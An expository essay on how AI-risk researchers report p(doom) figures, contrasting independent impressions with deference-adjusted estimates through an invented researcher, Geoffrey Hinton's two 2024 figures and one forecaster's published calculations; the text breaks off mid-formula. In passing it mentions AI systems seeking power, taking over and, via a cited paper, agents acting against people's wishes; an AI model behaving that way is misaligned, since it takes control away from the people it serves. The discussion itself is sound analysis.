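# Personal Impressions and Deference-Adjusted Estimates in Public Statements of AI Risk

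## The two numbers a researcher can report

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often state a probability, informally called p(doom), that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. Well-informed people give very different figures, and many of them think it reasonable to move some way towards one another because of the disagreement alone. Someone who does so has two probabilities, one based on their own study of the question and one that also takes the disagreement into account. Researchers and their critics dispute which one a researcher must tell the public in order to be honest. They also dispute whether the adjusted figure, when it is lower, reflects fair-minded moderation or serves as an excuse to soften an alarming message.

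Ruth, an invented researcher, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 40% based on her own reasoning. She then learns that a group of colleagues who have read the same papers, and whom she considers as able as herself, put it at 5%. She can't find a flaw in their reasoning or her own, but she doubts that she alone is right, so she settles on 15%. As a weighted average, this gives her own figure a weight of two sevenths and theirs five sevenths. A journalist then asks her how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

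Ruth's answer is 15% if the journalist wants to know what she believes, meaning what she would bet on, and 40% if the journalist wants to know what her own years of study led her to. The lower figure consists mostly of other people's opinions, which the journalist could get by calling those people. The word "think" covers both numbers, so either one, given without a label, will mislead a listener who assumes it is the other. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the public two such figures in 2024.

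The 40% is Ruth's independent impression, a term Michael Aird uses in *Independent impressions* (2021) for roughly what a person would believe if they set aside other people's disagreement and how trustworthy those people seem. The 15% is her all-things-considered credence, or adjusted estimate for short, which combines the evidence behind her impression with what she knows about other people's views. Aird wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk. The forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* (2022) gives the same definition in terms of deference, which means moving towards a view because someone else holds it, and allows deference only in an all-things-considered belief.

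In *Impression track records*, Katja Grace (2017) calls the adjusted figure a "belief", meaning what a person would actually bet on, given that they are not vastly more reliable than everyone whose impression differs. In her example, a friend's project strikes her as stupid and bound to fail, but several other friends who work on similar projects are excited about it. She might decide that the project will probably succeed, though it looks no more exciting to her than before. She would then sincerely hold both the impression that the project is unpromising and the belief that it is promising.

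An explicit calculation adds another number. Suppose Ruth keeps a spreadsheet that multiplies three guesses: an 80% chance that somebody builds AI systems able to overpower humanity this century, a 75% chance that such systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop them. The product is 30%. Ruth raises her figure to 40% because she thinks the spreadsheet omits other routes to disaster, such as a small group using obedient systems to seize power. So 30% is her model output, 40% is her impression and 15% is her adjusted estimate. Only the step from 40% to 15% reflects deference to her colleagues, and it cuts her estimate by more than half. A reader who compared the 30% in her published spreadsheet with the 15% she gave on the radio would wrongly conclude that deference had halved her estimate.

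### Other people's reasons and other people's verdicts

Ruth can read everything her colleagues write, argue with them for weeks, and still form an independent impression. If one of them points out that developers could run many separate monitoring systems over a dangerous model, and this argument convinces Ruth that her 50% chance of failing to stop it was too high, her impression falls, say from 40% to 32%. If the same colleague says only "I'd put it at 5%", her impression stays the same and only her adjusted estimate can move. Grace allows for an intermediate case, in which hearing another person's view changes how the question looks to the listener, and so changes the listener's impression too.

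Deference is therefore a guess about arguments that Ruth has not heard or appreciated, and how far she should defer depends on why the others disagree. One commenter under Aird's essay notes that people may be unconcerned about a risk because they know a persuasive argument against it, or because they have thought about it very little and worrying about it is unfashionable. A good argument that Ruth has missed would justify a large adjustment, while fashion would justify hardly any, but she cannot tell from the 5% figure alone which reason lies behind it.

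Nobody's impression is entirely free of deference, either. The forum's wiki records that the economist Robin Hanson raised this difficulty in 2009. He asked whether a fact belongs to people's impressions or to their beliefs if one person has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago. A commenter under Grace's post makes a similar point about numbers. An initial estimate of 20% already includes things one has picked up from other people about related questions, and sometimes one has anticipated the other side's figure and moved towards it before the conversation starts. Ruth has probably never trained a leading AI model, and she trusts other people's measurements of what such models can do.

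A workable definition has to be narrower than the wiki's. An impression sets aside other people's verdicts on the question itself but may rest on their testimony about other matters. Even this distinction is hard to maintain. Two commenters under Aird's essay suspect that when a person tries to hold both views, each will influence the other, so a researcher who says "40% by my own reasoning" is giving an approximation. It is likely to be a rough one if she has spent ten years in an office where everyone or no one is alarmed.

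Many people in AI safety call the impression an "inside view", which invites confusion with an older contrast from psychology. Psychologists who study forecasting use "inside view" for a judgement built from the details of the case at hand, and "outside view" for one that starts from a base rate, meaning how often things of the same kind have turned out that way. An independent impression can be either kind of view, and so can a judgement that someone defers to. Ruth could have reached her 40% by asking how often in history a more capable group has displaced a weaker one. That would be an outside view in the psychologists' sense, but still an independent impression, because she would not be deferring to anybody. Her colleagues' 5% might come from close inspection of how companies train their systems, in which case moving towards it would bring their inside views into her adjusted estimate.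 Aird turned down a suggestion to rename the pair "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs" because of this possible confusion. He also thought that "outside belief" wrongly suggests a belief that excludes one's own impression, when it is partly based on that impression.

### Where the distinction comes from

The idea developed from an argument about conformity in April 2008 on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about human rationality. The psychologist Solomon Asch had placed volunteers among actors who unanimously gave a wrong answer to a simple question about the lengths of lines. In *Conformity Questions*, Hal Finney (2008) reviewed the data and found less conformity than the experiment's reputation suggests. The group contradicted each volunteer 12 times. A quarter of the volunteers never gave way, 5% gave way every time, and 32% of the answers overall were wrong. Finney was dismayed because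 he thought the volunteers should have conformed more. He argued that when eight people contradict what a person sees, the eight are usually right, just as friends who tell someone they drink too much are usually worth listening to.

A reader who accepts this advice will soon want to know what each of the eight saw before listening to the other seven. On 12 April, Rolf Nelson commented that English had no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". Finney (2008) responded the same day in *Naming beliefs*, inviting suggestions. He added that this unadjusted belief is arguably more helpful to know, even for majoritarians, who think that one should generally go along with the majority. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the rationality forum LessWrong and became one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, proposed "independent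 impression" and "uncorrected impression". Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". LessWrong's wiki reports that no clear consensus emerged. In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended on LessWrong that people separate their "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, from their "beliefs". The idea was then little used for several years.

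The distinction between impressions and beliefs came up again in 2017, when Grace proposed that people keep a record of how often their impressions prove right, separately from their beliefs. She argued that forming a good first judgement and combining everyone's judgements well may be different skills. The purpose of a track record is to show how much weight a source deserves, and it is simpler to learn which sources are good than which people are good at combining sources. In October of that year Gregory Lewis, defending a strong form of modesty about one's own opinions, independently distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered", and held that the by-my-lights figure is usually more useful to publish. Claire Zabel pointed out in a comment that his two credences were the impressions and beliefs that others had already named.

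In a 2021 essay, Aird collected this material into working rules. He tries to keep track of his impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which of the two he is reporting. One purpose is to avoid information cascades, in which people repeat views they took from one another and the group grows more certain without learning anything. In his own example, he found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia is more likely than human extinction. He knew that few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed, so he moved his all-things-considered belief part of the way towards theirs, but he still stated his impression from time to time.

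On Aird's account, Ruth may give the journalist either number, provided she labels it. He added in the discussion that the best choice, or whether to give both, depends on the context. He tries always to base decisions on the adjusted figure. One commenter disputed this for choices of career and research topic, arguing that if everyone acts on much the same adjusted belief, they may all work on the single most likely scenario, whereas people who follow their own impressions will spread out roughly as the community's opinions do. The commenter added that people understand their own view in more detail than a borrowed one, and may work harder for it. Aird accepted the points about detail and motivation. He replied to the worry about crowding that people differ in what they are good at, and that a community that keeps its uncertainty in view can spread its efforts deliberately. The exchange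 suggests that the adjusted number may not be the only one that matters in practice, since Ruth might reasonably use 15% when betting and still choose her career based on her own 40%.

### What p(doom) refers to

A listener who knows that Ruth's 40% is an impression still doesn't know which event it refers to. According to Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* (2026), the term means the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes from AI, but the exact outcomes differ from one prediction to another. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community around LessWrong. It reached a wide public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn about AI. In a survey that year, AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. Most people who quote a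 p(doom) in an interview specify neither the event nor the period.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people may mean by the term. It can be the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also be a conditional probability, the chance that people die soon after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across the board, or a system that far exceeds them. Someone who expects present methods to stall, but thinks real AGI would be very hard to control, may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. One commenter adds that people usually give the number without specifying how governments respond to the risk, though that response could change the number a great deal.

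The outcome being estimated varies as much as the date. In a LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant complains that the term shifts between AI takeover, human extinction from any cause, extinction through AI takeover and the loss of all future value, and thinks the probabilities of these are quite different. Disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, causes the most confusion. When *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum readers to define doom, about 80% of the 21 who answered did not count it. The sample was tiny and self-selected, but the result conflicts with the wording of the researcher survey and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A commenter in the thread *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*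 observes that many people would not use the word "doom" even for a strong form of permanent disempowerment, although it falls within Bostrom's definition.

Ruth's case shows that figures can differ widely even when the beliefs behind them are the same. Suppose her 40% consists of 10% for extinction and 30% for disempowerment without extinction. She thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build the dangerous systems this century, so her figure if they are built is about 50%. Her figure for a catastrophe before 2035 might be 5%. She could truthfully answer the journalist's question with 50%, 40%, 10% or 5%, and all of these are impressions.

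Deferring to other people's estimates also makes sense only when they give the probability of the same event by the same date. If the 5% from Ruth's colleagues also referred to the years before 2035, they and Ruth agreed from the start, and she had no reason to lower her figure for the century to 15%. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists the gap between a speaker's "inside view" and "ultimate" probability as another source of confusion, and recommends dropping the term "p(doom)". Others in the LessWrong discussion would keep the numbers but ask a more precise question, such as how likely an AI takeover is.

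### Three explanations of a low figure

Suppose the public hears only Ruth's 15%, and everyone agrees on the event and the date. Ruth may have a low impression, meaning that her own reasoning gives 15% and she has adjusted nothing. She may be deferring sincerely, as in the original story, having reasoned her way to 40% and then lowered her estimate because she takes her colleagues' views seriously. Or she may be softening strategically, which means stating a lower risk than she believes in order to seem credible or keep influence. In that case her adjusted estimate is 25% or 40%, and she says 15% because she expects a higher number to end her invitations to advise ministers. She states something she does not believe only in this last case, but a colleague who has heard her argue for 40% in private may accuse her of softening even when she is deferring sincerely.

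Researchers have obvious motives for softening their estimates. A comment under *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs*, another LessWrong post, observes that people may keep a well-founded belief to themselves because they expect a strong negative reaction unrelated to the evidence. Such silence is not softening, which requires a misleading statement, but the same pressure is behind both. Grace describes a milder motive that does not require dishonesty. People whose impression and belief differ suspect that the impression is wrong, so they expect to look worse if they advertise it. They therefore tend to publish only the adjusted figure, and when the impression was more alarming, the public hears only the calmer figure.

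We should expect the speaker to behave differently under each of the three explanations. Someone whose own impression is low should be able to defend 15% without citing anyone else's opinion. Someone who defers sincerely should be able to say where she started and whose views moved her, and should raise her figure if those people raised theirs. Someone who softens her figure will tend to give a higher one among friends or in an anonymous survey, where candour is less risky. None of these signs is conclusive, because people speak loosely in private and forget how they reached a number. More than one explanation can also be true. Ruth may defer in good faith but, among the able people who disagree with her, have chosen those who say 5% over those who say 80% because 5% is more comfortable to repeat.

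## Geoffrey Hinton's two figures (2024)

Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI systems and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for that work. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and interviewers have been asking him to quantify them ever since. He gave two figures in a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's YouTube recording is dated 27 June 2024, and the passage begins about 38 minutes in. Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then offered 10% to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He added that people certainly had a good chance of surviving, but that they had better think very hard about how to do it.

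Like Ruth, Hinton seems to have had an independent impression (more than 50%) and an adjusted estimate (10% to 20%), though he used neither term. Ruth thought a catastrophe unlikely both before and after her adjustment, at 40% and then 15%. Hinton thought a catastrophe more likely than not when he relied on his own reasoning, but the figure he gave after taking everyone else's opinion into account implies that it probably won't happen. Two people who each heard a different one of his numbers would therefore disagree about whether he expects a catastrophe.

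### His other statements from 2023 to 2026

At first Hinton would not give a number. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, said it was somewhere between 0% and 100%, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". News articles repeated those two words without their context, so someone posted the transcript online as *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, and guessed that Hinton might give the risk significant weight but not want to state a figure on the record. Hinton began to speak of a chance of about 10% that same year, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

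Two of his other remarks also include the number 50, so they are easy to confuse with the METR answer. On 14 June 2024, thirteen days before the date on METR's recording, he gave a television interview that BNN Bloomberg published as *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. The 50% in that interview is the chance that AI becomes more intelligent than people within 20 years, not the chance that people survive.

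The June figures are hard to fit together. If AI must be smarter than people to destroy them, the chance that it does so within 20 years can't be higher than the chance that such AI exists by then, which Hinton had just put at 50%. His "more than 50%" must either cover a longer period or assume that somebody builds the smarter AI. In the second case, his own estimate for the next 20 years would be over 25% (half of more than half), and only the drop from there to 10% or 20% would come from other people's opinions. Hinton was speaking off the cuff and probably didn't do this calculation, but the difference between his two figures still doesn't show how much he deferred.

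In the other remark, published in The Spectator Australia, Hinton gave what he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal: someone who faces two alternatives and has very little understanding of what is going on "should say 50 per cent". Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference and usually associate it with Pierre-Simon Laplace. Its well-known weakness is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the alternatives are extinction and survival, but one third if they are extinction, permanent loss of control and a good future. If Hinton's impression at METR began as a 50% of this kind, he had good reason to let other people's opinions move it a long way, because someone whose figure expresses ignorance should readily revise it in response to anyone who knows something. "More than 50%" suggests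 that he had further reasons, such as his often repeated argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

From late 2024 Hinton's public figure hardly changed, but the period it covered shrank. That December he told BBC Radio 4 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the next 20 years, and he replied "more or less", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). They agreed that this meant a 20% chance of losing everybody rather than a certainty of losing a fifth of humanity. Hinton also called such numbers "all just gut feelings" and said there was no really good way to estimate them.

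In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans within ten years, as The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported. Coxon put the chance above 10%. The BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about it the next day. He thought that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate and that 1% would be silly, but said that nobody knew how to produce a proper estimate, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reported. He had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it was perhaps ten or fewer. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% to 20% over 30 years would be roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade, so 10% for the next ten years is the more alarming estimate, although someone who compared only the percentages would conclude that Hinton had not changed his mind since 2023.

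### How other people reported the figures

Most news reports give only the 10% to 20% figure, which is usually the only one Hinton gave the journalist. In October 2026, for example, *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) covered Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had complained that the figure was "not grounded on science". The article does not mention a higher figure.

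Campaigners, by contrast, have tended to quote only the higher figure. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, collects alarming remarks by scientists in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and ends the quotation before the word "but". The page calls the remark one of his "personal estimates", which fairly describes an independent impression. But the next entry gives about 20% for Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. A reader would think that Hinton was more than twice as worried as Bengio, although Hinton's adjusted range also reaches 20%. A reading list for an online video, *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, likewise cites a clip on X for the higher figure and leaves out the lower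 one.

The book's case for alarm hardly depends on the higher figure, since its own note on the page argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. The note also corrects Hinton's statement earlier in the video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster, and calls that level of certainty insane. Hinton was therefore wrong about at least one prominent person's opinion in the same session in which he described a figure based on everybody's opinions. The error would have raised his adjusted estimate, if it had any effect, and it shows how adjusting for disagreement can add errors when one is mistaken about what other people think.

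Some writers took the gap for a change of mind, but they disagree about its direction. Macao News' *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024) treated the Radio 4 figure as a rise from an earlier 10%. JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* cites a BBC interview from the same month as evidence of a fall from roughly 50% in 2023, and suggests that Hinton had noticed the field responding to his warnings. In the METR recording, Hinton gave both the high and low figures in a single answer in June 2024, so the difference between them can't be a change of mind. The 10% to 20% range was also at least six months old when the newspapers reported it as news.

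Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates is the most complete of the published versions. It gives both numbers and labels them "all-things-considered" and "independent impression". The labels are the editors' interpretation, though, and by using the first, they assume that 10% to 20% is what Hinton believes.

### Which of the two he believes

Modest epistemology is the view that people should give their own impression little or no more weight than those of others who are equally able and informed. If it is right, Hinton ought to believe the lower figure, and if he does, he is sincere when he reports it. Suppose a doctor thinks a scan probably shows a tumour, then learns that four equally good colleagues have looked at the same scan and think it probably doesn't. She tells the patient that a tumour is possible but unlikely. She isn't hiding her real opinion, because her colleagues' readings are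 evidence about the scan and she has changed her opinion in response. Telling the patient only her first impression would be misleading.

But modest epistemology is a theory of what people should believe, and Hinton may not have managed it. The doctor no longer thinks that there is probably a tumour, whereas Hinton said, in the present tense, that he "actually" thought the risk was more than 50%. A person can accept that the experts' disagreement should lower their estimate to 15% and remain as convinced as before, just as someone can accept the safety statistics for flying and still expect the plane to crash. In that case, 10% to 20% would be the figure Hinton thinks he should hold, and he could offer it in good faith without yet believing it.

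Katja Grace's definition of a belief as what a person would actually bet on is little help here. Hinton does act on some of his expectations about AI. TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried than ever* reported that he has spread his money across three banks because he thinks AI will help criminals attack them. But he can't hedge against extinction this way, since nobody would be left to collect on the bet. His public conduct doesn't show which figure he believes either. He gave up his job, he asks governments to intervene, and he told BNN Bloomberg that companies should spend 20% to 30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control. All of this makes sense at 10% as well as at 50%, since, as Hinton points out, nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

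Right after giving both numbers in the METR session, he said that people certainly have a good chance of surviving. This is a small piece of evidence for the lower figure of 10% to 20%, because the remark would be slightly odd from someone who thinks survival is less likely than not. He may, however, have been trying to end on a hopeful note.

### What he could sincerely assert

The link between sincerity and belief may be less simple than that. Philosophers have long disputed what a person must think or know to be entitled to assert something, and several have written about people who hold a view that their peers reject.

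Timothy Williamson gives the strictest of the well-known accounts. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that a person should assert something only if they know it, and that high probability is not enough. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets should not say before the draw that it will lose, because they don't know that it will, even though it almost certainly will. The rule also explains why it is natural to challenge a speaker with "How do you know?" and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is."

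Neither of Hinton's figures seems to satisfy Williamson's rule. Even if people can know things about probabilities as well as plain facts, as Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), Hinton would have to know that the risk is more than 50%. He seems unable to know this when people he regards as his equals have considered the matter and put the risk far lower. His lower range has the same problem. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%, and Yudkowsky puts it above 95%. Lying between these estimates does not make a figure known, and Hinton has said several times that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

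Hinton can know that his own reasoning leads him above 50% and that many able people disagree. His answer at METR came close to asserting just that. He introduced the higher figure with "I actually think", which made it a report of his own thinking, and he described the lower one by how he had reached it. A headline breaks the rule when it presents the same numbers as plain facts about the world.

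Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) is more favorable to the higher figure. Barnett notes that philosophers defend theories that many of their peers reject. If disagreement should lower their confidence as much as some of them think, then those who keep believing their theories are irrational, and those who stop believing them but keep defending them seem insincere. Barnett answers that philosophers can sincerely hold a view without believing it, if they reach it by "insulated" reasoning, which sets aside the doubts that disagreement raises. He compares this to working on a logic puzzle as part of a team. A player who learns that the others have all reached a different answer may well expect them to be right, but can still sincerely put forward the answer that the player's own working supports.

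This is nearly the same idea as an independent impression, worked out separately. On Barnett's account, Hinton would be sincere in telling a seminar that he thinks the risk is more than 50%, even if he would bet at 15%. The account applies less clearly to a radio interview. Philosophers mostly want each other's arguments, and they know that a colleague who defends a theory may not be confident that it is true. A radio listener who asks Hinton about the end of humanity probably wants to know how worried to be. She can't use a figure that leaves out the other experts' views unless he tells her that it does.

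Will Fleisher also argues that people can properly assert things they do not believe. In *Rational Endorsement* (2018) and *Endorsement and Assertion* (2021), he describes endorsement, an attitude that researchers take towards their own theories. Researchers who endorse a theory commit to it for the purposes of research, which involves developing it, defending it against objections and using it to plan further work. They can do this while thinking the theory is probably false, and can have good reasons to, since a field makes more progress when its members pursue different ideas than when they all pursue the current favourite. They can therefore properly assert a theory they endorse but do not believe, provided that the conversation is part of that research.

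The proviso excludes most of Hinton's interviews. Suppose a geologist champions a minority theory that implies a certain volcano will erupt within the year. She can argue for an eruption at a conference, where her colleagues know she is arguing one side of a debate. But when the mayor of the town below asks her whether to evacuate, she has to say how likely she really thinks an eruption is. METR's staff are specialists and might be like the geologist's colleagues, but the BBC's audience is more like the mayor. Endorsement also suits theories better than it suits numbers. Hinton could endorse the theory that advanced AI systems will seek power, and defend it in papers and lectures, but it is hard to see what it would mean for him to champion "more than 50%" while believing 15%.

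The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson would instead direct the suspicion at people who don't adjust. Their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004) builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same prior probabilities and update them rationally on different evidence, their current estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge between them. This means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Real people constantly agree to disagree, and Cowen and Hanson think the main reason is that each assumes he reasons better than the others. The same people object when somebody else assumes this, so they break a standard that they apply to everyone else. Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, mostly through self-deception rather than deliberate lying.

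Hinton had publicly made almost this complaint about LeCun. LeCun considered the risk of an AI takeover minuscule, and Hinton objected that this put "a miniscule weight on the opinions of many other equally qualified experts", as Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reported. If Hinton had then said publicly only that the risk was more than 50%, LeCun could have made the same objection to him. By Cowen and Hanson's standard, 10% to 20% is the more honest of Hinton's figures, because to reach it he had to apply to himself the rule he had used against LeCun.

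Their argument assumes that the other people are honest and have thought about the matter. If Hinton believed that some of the low estimates came from wishful thinking, or from working for a company that sells AI, he could justifiably discount them. His phrase "everybody I know" doesn't indicate whether he did, or how much weight he gave to anyone's estimate, including his own.

### "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less"

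The "because" in this remark can be read in two ways. On an epistemic reading, other people's lower estimates are evidence that Hinton's own figure is too high. He avoids saying "more than 50%" for the same reason that the doctor avoids telling her patient that there is probably a tumour. On a strategic reading, he would sound like a crank if he said "more than 50%" when most experts say much less, so he keeps that number to himself and offers one that people will take seriously.

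Hinton's statements around that time better support the epistemic reading. He went straight on to describe a figure that takes other people's opinions into account, which would be odd if they mattered to him only as an audience. His complaint about LeCun shows that he already thought experts should give weight to one another's opinions. He also stated the higher figure on camera, so it is unlikely that he wanted to hide it. If he had wanted above all to sound respectable, he could have gone lower than 10% to 20%, but he called 1% silly on national television.

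The strategic reading also has some support. Hinton's remark is about what he says, and he did not tell the audience that the others had changed what he thinks. "Plausible" can mean a figure that he finds credible or one that other people will. His later comments show that he pays attention to how an audience will react. Asked about moral concern for AI systems in October 2026, he replied that anyone who starts talking about moral duties to these alien beings will lose their listeners, according to 凤凰网. He also said that he would rather be selfish and side with humans, so he may not have been hiding a different view. In the same interview, he responded to Huang by saying that he was not predicting anything specific and gave a figure to convey that the risk is serious. If he chose the number for its effect on listeners, he may not have considered very carefully whether it is exactly what he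 believes.

Hinton may have had both motives, but the strategic one alone would not mean he softened his estimate. If he kept quiet about his impression because he feared ridicule, but had moved to 10% or 20% after considering what other people thought, then every figure he gave the press was his honest estimate. At most, he could be faulted for leaving out something his listeners would have liked to know. He softened his estimate only if his belief stayed above the range he was quoting, and neither reading of "because" establishes that it did.

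We can't safely assume that his explanation applies to the figures he has given since. When Thompson put 20% to him in July 2025, Hinton accepted it and called it a gut feeling, without mentioning other people's opinions. The 20% may have been the same adjusted estimate, a personal impression that had fallen, or a number he had got used to repeating. His private figure may still be higher than the 10% he gave *Newsnight* in 2026, but the only direct evidence for this is an answer from two years earlier, when he thought the danger was further away.

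## How an adjusted estimate is calculated: one forecaster's 42% and 17% (2025 and 2026)

Hinton did not tell METR how he got from more than 50% to a range of 10% to 20%. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has twice published every step of a similar adjustment. In June 2025 he estimated a 37.5% chance that AI would doom humanity based on his own reasoning, then cut it to 3.38% after accounting for other people's views and the record of past predictions. By August 2026 the estimate from his own reasoning had risen only slightly, to 42.22%, but his adjusted estimate had risen fivefold, to 17.42%.

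### From a list of claims to 42%

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) borrowed a list of 11 claims from Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Each claim is a possible reason to expect no catastrophe, such as that AGI isn't coming soon or that AI won't try to conquer the universe. According to Shapira, anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gave nearly all the claims a probability and combined the probabilities.

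Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, went through the list again. He gives a 95% chance that AGI arrives by about 2040 and a 99% chance that AI can go far beyond human intelligence, or 94% for both. Doom can then happen in two ways. In the more likely one, the AI can physically threaten people (99%), its intelligence does not make it good (85%), it tries to take over (75%) and efforts to align it with human wishes fail (80%). Multiplying these by the 94% gives 47.5%. People then fail to stop the AI (70%) and it does not spare them (99%), which leaves 33%. In another 46.6% of cases, superhuman AI exists but does not turn on humanity. Robins gives a 20% chance that the future still goes badly in those cases, which adds 9 points and brings the total to 42.2%.

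This number comes from a model, but Robins also treats it as his impression. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a podcast episode recorded a few weeks after the first post, Robins described the 2025 version as the number he would reach alone in a room, without other people or historical records to consult.

In 2025, Robins calculated his adjusted estimate by multiplying his own figure by three numbers he called Bayes factors. He used 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem to expect disaster. Their product is 0.09. His own figure was then 30.63%, so the adjusted estimate was 2.76%, which he put in the title of his Effective Altruism Forum post. Soon afterwards he read an Anthropic paper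 on AI agents that act against people's wishes, and cut his estimate of the chance that AI is aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That raised his own figure to 37.5% and the adjusted one to 3.38%. He changed the title on 23 June, but the post's address still contains 2.76.

A true Bayes factor compares how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false, and it multiplies the odds rather than the probability. A factor of 0.09, applied correctly, turns 37.5% into 5.1%. Robins's shortcut also capped the result at 9%, even for someone certain of doom. Only two of his three factors adjust for deference. The other, the failure of past prophecies, is an ordinary argument from history, so by the definitions used here his impression in 2025 was nearer 28% than 37.5%.

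The factors also changed easily. During the podcast, Shapira read out endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by former US security officials and argued that insiders were more worried than Robins assumed. By the end, Robins had revised his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate from 3% to 8%, and had left the 37.5% unchanged.

### Why the adjusted figure rose fivefold

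In 2026 Robins dropped two of the factors altogether. He decided that religious prophecies were the wrong comparison for warnings by leading scientists, and that trusting the silence of developers and officials had been politically naive. He kept the superforecasters, but instead of multiplying by a factor he took an average, with a weight of 60% on their median forecast of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

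0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 16.89% + 0.53% = 17.42%

Robins describes the 60% as a reduction from the 80% he gave superforecasters the year before. This is nearly right, because multiplying by 0.2, as he did in 2025, has the same effect as giving 80% of the weight to a forecast of zero. Robins had quoted a superforecaster figure of 0.12%, the forecast of the sceptical group in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, but the 2025 method didn't use it, so any other low number would have led to the same result.

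Combining each year's claims with each year's adjustment separates the two causes of the rise.

| | 2025 adjustment | 2026 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 claims (37.5%) | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| 2026 claims (42.2%) | 3.8% | 17.4% |

If Robins had revised only his claims about AI, his adjusted figure would have risen from 3.4% to 3.8%. If he had changed only the adjustment, it would have risen to 15.5%. The new claims account for between 0.4 and 1.9 points of the 14-point rise, depending on which change one counts first. Robins had become surer that AGI was coming and more doubtful that intelligence brings moral goodness, which both raise the figure, but he had also raised his estimate of the chance that people could stop a rogue system from 20% to 30%, which lowers it.

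Robins says that most of the increase came from changing the model. He changed his mind about the adjustment partly because superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress and developers had begun to warn publicly of disaster. This news was mainly evidence about whose opinion to trust, but someone who saw only the two headlines would probably think he had learned that AI was five times as dangerous as he had supposed.

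### Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. Robins used linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves. If *w* is the weight people give their own view, then

adjusted probability = *w* × own probability + (1 − *w*) × others' probability.

The main alternative is logarithmic pooling, which averages log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and the rule is

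adjusted log odds = *w* × own log odds + (1 − *w*) × others' log odds.

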